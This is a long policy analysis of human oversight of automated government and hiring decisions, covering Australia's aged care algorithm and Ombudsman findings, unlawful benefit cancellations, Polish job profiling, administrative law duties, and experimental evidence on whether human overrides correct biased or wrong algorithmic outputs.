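An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for review and finalised 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. That is about 13%. Aged Care Guide published a different set of outcomes while the Senate was considering a bill on the tool:

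| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The department changed about 24% of these 541 decisions, or 59% of those it reviewed on their merits. Neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and many people with a good case never ask. The same Rules presumably bind the reviewing official. If so, she can correct a wrong entry or take account of a changed condition, but she cannot decide that the algorithm undervalued needs that the assessor recorded correctly.

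### The Ombudsman's findings

In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, had already warned agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. His report on the aged care tool, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also said the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework, and perhaps still misunderstood them.

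EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings. The public could not learn how an assessor's entries produced a result, and Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, an official had argued in an internal email that experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. Both descriptions can be accurate, because someone with the equations can follow every step but an older person who receives only a level cannot.

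The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. One concerned explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other concerned a body to audit such decisions.

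The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain why Aged Care Guide reported that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction, although the department had tested earlier versions on thousands of people.

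Another finding was that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports, drawing on The Guardian. This weakens the department's assurance that assessors contribute clinical judgement through their entries. It also complicates the case for letting assessors override the tool, which would be safer if their qualifications had been verified.

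The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong level, so it could not establish Orange City Life's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate. The number of wrong results remains unknown, but Anderson could show that the department had no good way to find and correct them.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The two are more alike in their lack of transparency than in their legal position. Robodebt's averaging conflicted with the statute, whereas the Aged Care Rules expressly prescribe how to classify people. A badly underfunded client may therefore have received exactly what the Rules provide.

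### Restoring a human decision

Politicians had begun to act before the Ombudsman finished. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it although the governing Labor Party voted against it. On 2 July, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised the government would introduce its own mechanism instead. Aged Care Insite later reported that the bill had stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate.

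The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Under the procedure it announced in July, assessors can refer results to the department if they consider them wrong. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower procedure for complex cases.

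With an override, the delegate could herself raise the funding level of the man whose wife is about to have an operation, and record why. Under the government's plan, his assessor would first have to consider his circumstances exceptional and refer his case, and the department would then have to agree. The plan keeps decisions more uniform, since a small central team can compare cases, but it takes longer and helps only people whose assessors refer them.

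A delegate who took Anderson's "best interests" test literally could raise nearly every classification, because almost anyone who needs care would be better off with more money. The clinical appropriateness test is easier to apply consistently, because the delegate can compare the person with others at the same level.

In November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee called for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, not only after a complaint. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

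### Discretion that the software left out

In aged care, neither the software nor the Rules allow anyone to change the level. In Australia's system for penalising unemployed people, the law gave officials a choice, but the software did not let them make it.

The Targeted Compliance Framework monitors whether people on unemployment benefits attend appointments and search for work. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give decision-makers at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the largely automated system did not reflect the change for more than two years. The Ombudsman's report on the failure had the words "when the law is changed but the system isn't" in its title, according to BSL's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance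 failings*.

The system automatically cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, puts the total at more than 1,000. The Ombudsman found that the agencies had acted "contrary to the law" and that the effect on vulnerable people may have been catastrophic.

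These cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion. An official who considered the cases might still have cancelled some payments, so the figure does not measure how many people should have kept their money. The program worked as specified throughout, but the change in the law had made the specification unlawful.

The Ombudsman's second report followed in December 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. Some of the remedies depend on both agencies, and the involvement of two agencies is also a likely reason the change in the law did not reach the software. The officials who follow legislation often work in a different place from the staff who maintain a program, so someone has to be responsible for telling those staff about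 changes in the law.

### Overrides that advisers rarely used

Staff may not override a system even when they have the legal power and a working button to do so. In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. An adviser at the local job centre asked 24 questions, and the program used the answers to estimate how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to do so. The profile determined what help the job centre could offer. People in the third profile, whom the program judged furthest from employment, qualified for very little.

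Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied the system in a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Advisers could change the profile, but official figures showed that they had done so in 0.58% of cases. The report said this was because advisers had little time to think about individual results, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and others believed that the computer was objective.

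If advisers had corrected every wrong profile, the program would have been right more than 99.4% of the time. Such accuracy is implausible for a short questionnaire about something as uncertain as a person's prospects of work. But the figure counts only formal changes. An adviser who disliked a likely result could have recorded an answer differently to avoid it, and the case would have been counted as agreement with the program.

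Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on collecting the data belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the scheme the following year. The Tribunal did not decide whether the advisers' power had been an adequate safeguard.

In October 2025 Australia's health department planned to monitor how often assessors used the override button and to raise improper use with their employers as part of managing the contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational". Monitoring made sense while most overrides were unlawful, but if Parliament restores the power to override and the department still treats each use as a possible breach of contract, assessors may avoid using it, as Polish advisers did.

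### The duties of an official who follows a recommendation

Administrative law has long dealt with officials who have discretion but do not use it. In the UK and other common-law countries, an authority must not "fetter" its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that no argument could change its mind.

In the leading English case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in 1970 that a ministry that handles many applications may adopt a precise policy, provided that it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A British statute allowed the government to give companies grants towards new equipment, and the ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25 each. The court upheld its refusal to give a grant to the British Oxygen Company, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each.

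An official may therefore follow a program's recommendations in nearly every case without breaking this rule. She breaks it if she has decided in advance to follow all of them, or if the statute gives her a choice but her employer forbids her to depart from them. A related rule prevents her from handing the decision to somebody else. In another case from 1970, the housing minister would not allow gravel digging on good farmland unless the agriculture minister agreed. The High Court in London overturned his planning decision because he had let a colleague decide a question that the law had given to him. A job centre adviser who accepts any profile the computer produces arguably does the same.

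The Australian cancellations would have been unlawful under the rule, because the program had no stage at which anyone could listen. The rule is of little use in aged care, because a delegate who has no discretion cannot fetter it. A client who wanted to challenge his funding level on similar grounds would have to challenge the Rules themselves, for instance by arguing that they go beyond what the Aged Care Act allows.

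English law also requires officials to find out enough before they decide. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability in its schools. He considered the council's change of course unreasonable. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said the issue was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

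An official who receives a program's recommendation must identify the question the statute requires her to decide, which may differ from the one the program addresses. She must also make reasonable inquiries, and relying on a recommendation that omits an important fact may not be enough. If her agency knows that many people who collect money for a funeral fail its income check, it could be reasonable to expect her to ask about unusual deposits.

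Courts apply the duty leniently. They mainly let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered its inquiries sufficient. An official with hundreds of files does not have to telephone everyone. Australian courts are even more reluctant to intervene, though they may do so if a decision-maker fails to make an obvious inquiry about a critical fact that is easy to establish.

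If the *Tameside* duty applied to the aged care delegate, it would mainly concern the accuracy of the entries, because that is all she decides. She could check every answer with the client, fully meet the duty and still approve a level she believes is wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Legal responsibility for a decision and moral blame for its effects can fall on different people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. She argues that this protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

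One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. They had made mistakes, but the people who designed the control panel had made those mistakes much more likely.

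The aged care delegate appears to be in a similar position. Her approval makes the classification legally a human decision, and the assessor is the person the client has met. Pugh told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". This is true, but it directs attention to the assessor's entries whenever a result looks wrong. It would be equally true of a perfect algorithm and of one that underestimates the needs of everybody with dementia.

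So far, however, the delegates have not taken much of the public blame. The Ombudsman directed his main criticism at the department, and senators have criticised the government. The arrangement creates the risk that Elish's concept describes, but publicity about the missing override has probably reduced it, because few families would blame a delegate once they knew that she could not have chosen differently. The planned referral route could increase the risk again. If assessors can refer exceptional cases, a department facing a complaint could ask why the assessor did not refer this one, even if she had only a few minutes to consider it and vague guidance on what counted as exceptional.

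### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more systematic test in 2018. They wanted to explain what "meaningful human control" requires, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In their view, a person who presses the final button does not necessarily have such control, and a system can be under human control without one. They proposed two conditions:

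- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking does not always require an override. If the algorithm responded to every fact that affects how much care people need, it would satisfy the condition even though the delegate could change nothing. It does respond to one of the government's reasons, giving the same funding to people with the same recorded needs. Nobody has published a test of whether that funding is enough, so this remains unknown. Tracking fails for the man whose wife is about to have an operation if the decisive fact appears only in free text.

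An override would let the system respond to that fact, but it could also make tracking worse. If some assessors raised the funding of clients who argued persistently, the results would depend on something other than need. Pugh's figures on the old system suggest that such variation is a real danger. The tracking condition therefore supports recorded overrides made for relevant reasons more than it supports unrestricted discretion.

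The delegate is a poor candidate for tracing. She understands the client's situation and knows that the family may hold her responsible, but she may not know how the equations weigh the answers. The officials and ministers who chose the design are better candidates, though Anderson's finding that the department did not understand its own legal framework raises doubts about whether they knew enough to meet the condition when the programme began. By mid-2026 ignorance was a much weaker excuse, since hundreds of people had asked for reviews and the Senate had voted to restore the override. Anyone who decided to keep the ban after that knew what assessors and clients objected to.

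Even if a minister satisfies the tracing condition, the older person may have nobody who can change the result. Tracing identifies who should answer for the outcome but does not provide a remedy. A minister could satisfy the condition by understanding the algorithm and accepting responsibility for it in Parliament, yet decline to change any classification.

The delegate remains responsible for what she controls. She has to check that the entries are accurate, tell the client about the right to a review, and report results she considers wrong. She may be tempted to record a client as less capable than he is so that the algorithm produces the level she thinks he needs. That might be kind to him, but it would make her entries false and hide the problem from the people who could change the algorithm. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result. The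 department could let a delegate record her disagreement and her reasons without giving her the power to change the level. Her signature would then no longer suggest that she agreed, and the department would learn which kinds of clients the algorithm classifies in ways experienced assessors reject.

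## Do human overrides make outcomes better?

A delegate who can override classifications could correct one that is too low, but she could also change one that was right. When most decisions are already right, even careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct.

### Corrections and wrong changes

Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 (2%) are unacceptable. Reviewers check them all, correct half of the unacceptable decisions and wrongly change 2% of the 9,800 sound ones. They correct 100 decisions but make 196 sound ones unacceptable, so the number of people with an unacceptable decision rises from 200 to 296. It rises even though the reviewers leave 98% of the sound decisions alone, because there are 49 sound decisions for every unacceptable one.

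The break-even rate of wrong changes, *s*, is the rate at which reviewers spoil exactly as many decisions as they correct:

9,800 × *s* = 100, so *s* ≈ 1.02%

Reviewers who corrected every unacceptable decision would still increase the number of unacceptable decisions if they wrongly changed more than 2.04% of the sound ones. If they wrongly changed 2%, there would be only four fewer unacceptable decisions.

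People can easily exceed such limits. If reviewers changed decisions at the rates at which participants flagged them in Jakob and colleagues' pay-rise experiment, they would correct about 150 of the 200 unacceptable decisions but wrongly change more than 1,600 sound ones. Trained staff with more time should do better, but they would have to make about one-eleventh as many wrong changes to do as much good as harm.

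The conclusion can change if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the 200 unacceptable decisions are all wrongful refusals, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as an undeserved payment. If the 196 wrong changes are all undeserved payments, the review prevents 500 units of harm and causes 196. The break-even rate rises to 5.1%. This review reduces total harm if a correction prevents more than 1.96 times as much harm as a wrong change causes.

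But reviewers may also turn justified payments into refusals. If half of the 196 wrong changes are of this kind, all 196 together cause 98 × 5 + 98 = 588 units of harm, and the review again does more harm than good. The tipping point is 76 wrongful refusals out of the 196 wrong changes. An agency can prevent this mistake by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals, although it then needs another way to catch undeserved payments.

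Giving reviewers decisions that are more likely to be wrong also helps. Suppose 1,000 claimants send in an explanation, and 100 of them have received an unacceptable decision. The same reviewers, looking only at these cases, would correct 50 decisions and spoil 18. They would correct fewer decisions than the 100 before, but they would also spoil far fewer and read a tenth of the files.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

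The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals override a discriminatory system more often than a fair one. The experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. They also borrowed 100 points from a lender, invested them to get 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. A "generic" model for each task used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, sex and nationality, while a "fair" model left out sex and nationality.

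The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic one. Those with advice saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic. The researchers told them whether their model took sex and nationality into account and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

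The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. This bias was designed in, because the models used sex and nationality as the researchers intended. It was also much easier to recognise than most designed-in outcomes, because the screen showed the grades for being male or German.

The professionals often overrode the models' advice, but they followed the generic models, which were discriminatory, as often as the fair ones. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

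Even weak advice shifted the results. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair models. It became a bias against women with the generic ones, according to a 2024 conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The breakdown in the 2025 report shows this reversal only among male professionals. The generic models also led Italian professionals to choose fewer Italians, while the fair ones did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans.

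The overrides did not make the choices more profitable either:

| Advice | Result of the professionals' choices | Result if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

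The professionals who worked without AI did no better than chance. The last column probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Apart from their own experience, the professionals had only the information that the models had, so they had little basis for correcting the models' advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer hires a man unless the woman is at least two points better, and the woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6. With accurate advice, the employer sees a gap of one point and hires the man. Without it, the employer might rate the woman 8 and the man 5, and hire the woman. They found no sign of this effect, since the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without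 it.

### Company interests

Professionals who always followed the advice would have earned more with the generic models than with the fair ones, so someone who cared only about results had a reason to accept the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, and several put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when they talked about decisions at work. One banking professional asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow company policy on which characteristics to favour.

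Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do. In the experiment, participants' statements about how much they had relied on the AI did not predict whether they had followed it. They also rated the generic models as no less fair than the others, despite the explanation they had received. But the interviews suggest a reason a reviewer may notice discrimination and leave it uncorrected. Such a reviewer would not meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions, even if they bore no ill will towards women or Italians.

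The participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the AI could. The experiment could not really test this belief, because the participants never met the applicants or read a CV.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this for reviewers who see the same few facts as the system. They are weaker evidence about officials who can find out more, for example by phoning the woman with the funeral money.

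### Screening applicants with biased recommendations

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people chose three of five job candidates, had a similar result for race. The AI advice was simulated, but its moderate level of bias was based on three real language models. The researchers measured how often these models ranked white candidates highest when comparing CVs with job descriptions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more or less biased, but the participants' tendency to follow the advice does not depend on which model it came from.

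Each participant saw one round without AI, one with neutral advice, one with moderately biased advice and one with extremely biased advice. For some participants, the moderately biased AI favoured white candidates for both well-paid and low-paid jobs. Their extremely biased AI followed a common American stereotype, recommending only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for low-paid ones. For the rest, both biases were reversed. The researchers excluded rounds in which a participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, so simple inattention does not explain the results. They also removed some rounds with a technical error, which left 1,526 rounds from 528 people.

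For low-paid jobs, participants chose a white majority 41% of the time without AI, 85% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 14% when it recommended only non-white ones. They resisted extreme advice slightly more than for well-paid jobs, but again reproduced moderate bias almost exactly.

The participants' choices were slightly more balanced than the AI's would have been alone, but far less balanced than those of people working without AI. Without a person, an AI that recommended only white candidates would have produced a white majority every time. With a person choosing for a well-paid job, this happened 90% of the time, compared with only 49% when people chose without AI. An employer that already uses the tool might conclude that a reviewer helps a little, but one still deciding whether to buy it should conclude that a reviewer will not make it safe.

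Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group with an idea, in this case race with social status. Employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. This evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also did not clearly change how closely people followed the AI, so it may have weakened their own stereotypes without making them better at checking the AI.

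### A field study of Danish recruiters

Unlike the participants in these experiments, recruiters at work can look for other candidates. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could check or skip this list before searching the database, and usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

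For each set of candidates, Kaya and Bogers calculated what amounts to an impact ratio, the selection rate of women divided by that of men:

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, for all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted from the list by recruiters who checked it | 0.79 |
| People the same recruiters found in later searches | 0.88 |
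| Everyone contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

The AI's lists were the least equal, perhaps because the system had learned from a period when recruiters could see candidates' names and photos. The combination of recruiter and AI came closest to equality, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that the two work better together than either does alone.

That conclusion is less secure than the finding that recruiters improved on the AI's lists. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. Women may therefore have been less likely to come up for the skipped vacancies in the first place, which could account for much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Comparing results within the checked vacancies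 avoids this problem. The ratio there rose from 0.71 for the AI's top recommendations to 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the list.

The search results hid each candidate's name, photo and sex, so recruiters probably couldn't have balanced their lists on purpose, although a CV can contain other clues to a candidate's sex. Closer attention may have helped. Even among recruiters who skipped the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.69 for the candidates they saw in the search results to 0.81 for those they contacted.

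The system worked as intended by matching CVs with job advertisements, so this is the kind of designed-in outcome that indirect discrimination law addresses. Kaya and Bogers could not establish whether the more equal lists were also better. Jobindex does not know who was hired, and the ratio compares all women with all men in the database, regardless of occupation. If more vacancies were in trades where few women work, the ratio would be below 1 even with perfect matching. Kaya also works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

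Professionals do not always make a list more equal. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which the AI's lists were already balanced by sex. People choosing from these lists kept the balance in some professions, but in others their strong preferences brought back the gap between the sexes.

### Earlier evidence from courts and child welfare

Researchers had already found that some overrides helped and others did harm. In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some participants an algorithm's risk score. According to the review *Man and machine*, those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also less likely to wrongly predict trouble from a defendant, whether Black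 or white. However, the score affected Black and white high-risk defendants unequally. People can therefore use a score in a way that adds a disparity, which a test of the algorithm alone would miss.

Real judges also depart from risk scores in ways that vary by group. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk tool that Virginia introduced for sentencing. *Man and machine* reports that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges departed from the tool's advice, and that Black convicts tended to get longer sentences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) adds that the tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected.

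Part of the reason in Virginia was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, whom the tool rated as high risk. If the aim is to predict reoffending, these overrides were mistakes. But many people think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime. By that standard, the judges were right to consider what offenders deserve, which the tool left out by design. No similar argument justifies longer sentences for Black convicts.

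The child welfare studies gave more encouraging results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives them a risk score based on the family's administrative records. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happened when a technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

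Two years later, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of the county's decisions with what would have happened if it had followed the algorithm alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation, and the screeners reduced that gap to 9%. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

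These two studies, often cited together, concern different problems. The wrong scores in the first came from a malfunction, and the screeners noticed that some scores did not fit the cases. The disparity in the second arose while the program was working as designed, so that study is better evidence about outcomes that result from a system's design. It does not establish that the screeners picked the right cases, because leaving more Black children uninvestigated can narrow the gap whether or not those children were in danger.

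Green and Chen's experiment was mainly about prediction errors, although the unequal effect of the advice was a separate problem. The Joint Research Centre's study, Wilson and colleagues' experiment and the Danish study all concern systems that treated groups differently without malfunctioning. None of these studies tested whether reviewers can correct a rule that is unlawful or that fits an unusual person badly, such as the check that refused the woman with the funeral money.

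### Why the results differ

Whether an override improves the outcome probably depends a good deal on what the reviewer knows. The child welfare screeners heard the caller's account, while the score came from administrative records. A caller might describe an immediate danger to a child whose family had barely any records. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, saw the same six characteristics as the generic models. When they disagreed with the advice, they were mostly weighing the same facts differently.

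Outcomes also depend on the options a reviewer has. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose from five people, while the Danish recruiters could search the whole database. The people the recruiters found by searching were a more equal group than those they picked from the AI's list. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a recommendation cannot add a candidate the system left out.

Professional experience alone does not seem to be enough to make overrides helpful, since the Joint Research Centre tested people who hire and lend for a living. But they had only 12 decisions to learn an unfamiliar tool, and they got no feedback. The child welfare screeners used their tool every day and could learn where it tended to go wrong. *Man and machine* also reports a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, so some reviewers' overrides can improve outcomes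 even if overrides do not help on average.

Reviewers' own preferences can make outcomes better or worse. The Joint Research Centre's participants overrode fair advice partly to suit their preferences among applicants, and strong preferences also undermined the balanced lists in the experiment that Kaya and Bogers cite. In Allegheny County, the screeners' judgements happened to counteract the program's disparity. No single study has varied information, options, experience and preferences, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

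### What an override rate can and cannot show

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers override a system, because software can count this automatically. In the example with 10,000 decisions, reviewers made 296 changes, an override rate of about 3%. The same rate is compatible with very different results:

| Corrected | Spoiled | Unacceptable decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96 | 96 |
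| 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 0 | 296 | 496 |

An override rate is more informative if the organisation knows from another source how often the system is wrong. If 2% of decisions are wrong and reviewers override 0.5% of all decisions, they can have corrected at most a quarter of the wrong ones. This is why the Polish advisers' override rate of 0.58% was so hard to reconcile with effective review. If reviewers override 10% of decisions when only 2% are wrong, at least four fifths of their overrides must be mistakes.

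A high rate of agreement does not prove that the system influenced anyone. *Man and machine* reports that judges followed the recommendations of a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions, so many of them would presumably have decided the same way without it.

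A count of overrides can also leave out discretion that people use elsewhere, as when an adviser adjusts an answer to avoid a result she dislikes. In fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation.

Comparing override rates between kinds of cases is more useful than reporting a single total. If reviewers override wrong outputs more often than sound ones, as the Allegheny screeners did, they can tell the two apart to some extent. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the fair and the discriminatory models equally often, which suggests that they could not tell the difference or did not act on it. An agency can also check whether reviewers reverse refusals for men more often than for women with similar cases.

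To judge whether overrides improve outcomes, someone has to decide which outputs were wrong. Later events sometimes show whether a prediction was right, although a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. They usually don't show whether an outcome that was designed into the system was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that earlier field studies mostly assumed there was a correct answer to compare decisions with, and that in fields such as college admissions there may not be one. Whether the grant rules should have excluded the woman with the funeral money is a legal and moral question that later events won't settle.

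An agency can still get a usable estimate by having experienced people decide a sample of cases without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided. They need an agreed standard and, where possible, the affected person's account. The sample has to include both decisions that reviewers changed and decisions they left unchanged. In the example, the agency could recheck all 296 changed decisions and would find that about a third of the changes were right. But the reviewers missed 100 unacceptable decisions among the 9,704 they left unchanged, so a random sample of 300 unchanged decisions would include only about three of the missed ones.

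## Audits, appeals and outside bodies

An agency that rechecks a sample of decisions, including those its reviewers left unchanged, no longer depends on one person spotting a problem in one file. In broader institutional oversight, auditors, regulators, ombudsmen, courts or representative bodies examine the system as a whole. They can find defects that no single file would reveal, such as a lower selection rate for women, but often only after people have lost money or work.

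### Impact assessments before deployment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess a system's possible effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. A private company that buys a hiring tool usually has no such duty.

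*EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, summarises what the deployer must describe: how it will use the system, whom the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update their answers when circumstances change. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

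An assessment can catch outcomes that someone could have foreseen. An official who asks which bank deposits are not income will probably think of loans, gifts and money held for relatives. One who asks who cannot attend an appointment at 7.30 a.m. will quickly think of single parents. The assessment will still miss outcomes that depend on circumstances nobody thinks of.

The deployer also assesses itself. It must notify the authority but does not have to wait for its approval. A warning helps only if it reaches the people who approve the system. Government lawyers had doubts about Robodebt's averaging in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention those doubts.

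Simple rule-based programs mostly fall outside the AI Act, but the GDPR requires an impact assessment for any processing of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains that the organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. A European agency that planned to check every applicant's bank account would probably have to carry out this assessment, whether or not its program counted as AI.

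### Sampling decisions

Once a system is running, an agency can recheck some of its decisions. The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and wrongly refuses 20 people each month because they were holding money for relatives. If it rechecks a random 10% of decisions, the chance that it misses all 20 cases is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But an auditor may not recognise such a case. If she recognises one in three, her chance of finding any particular case is one in 30, and her chance of finding none in a month is (29/30)²⁰, or about 51%. Her chance of finding none in six months is below 2%, but by then the agency has wrongly refused 120 people.

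An auditor who has only the bank statement will not recognise any of these cases, however large the sample. The agency therefore needs to contact at least some of the sampled claimants.

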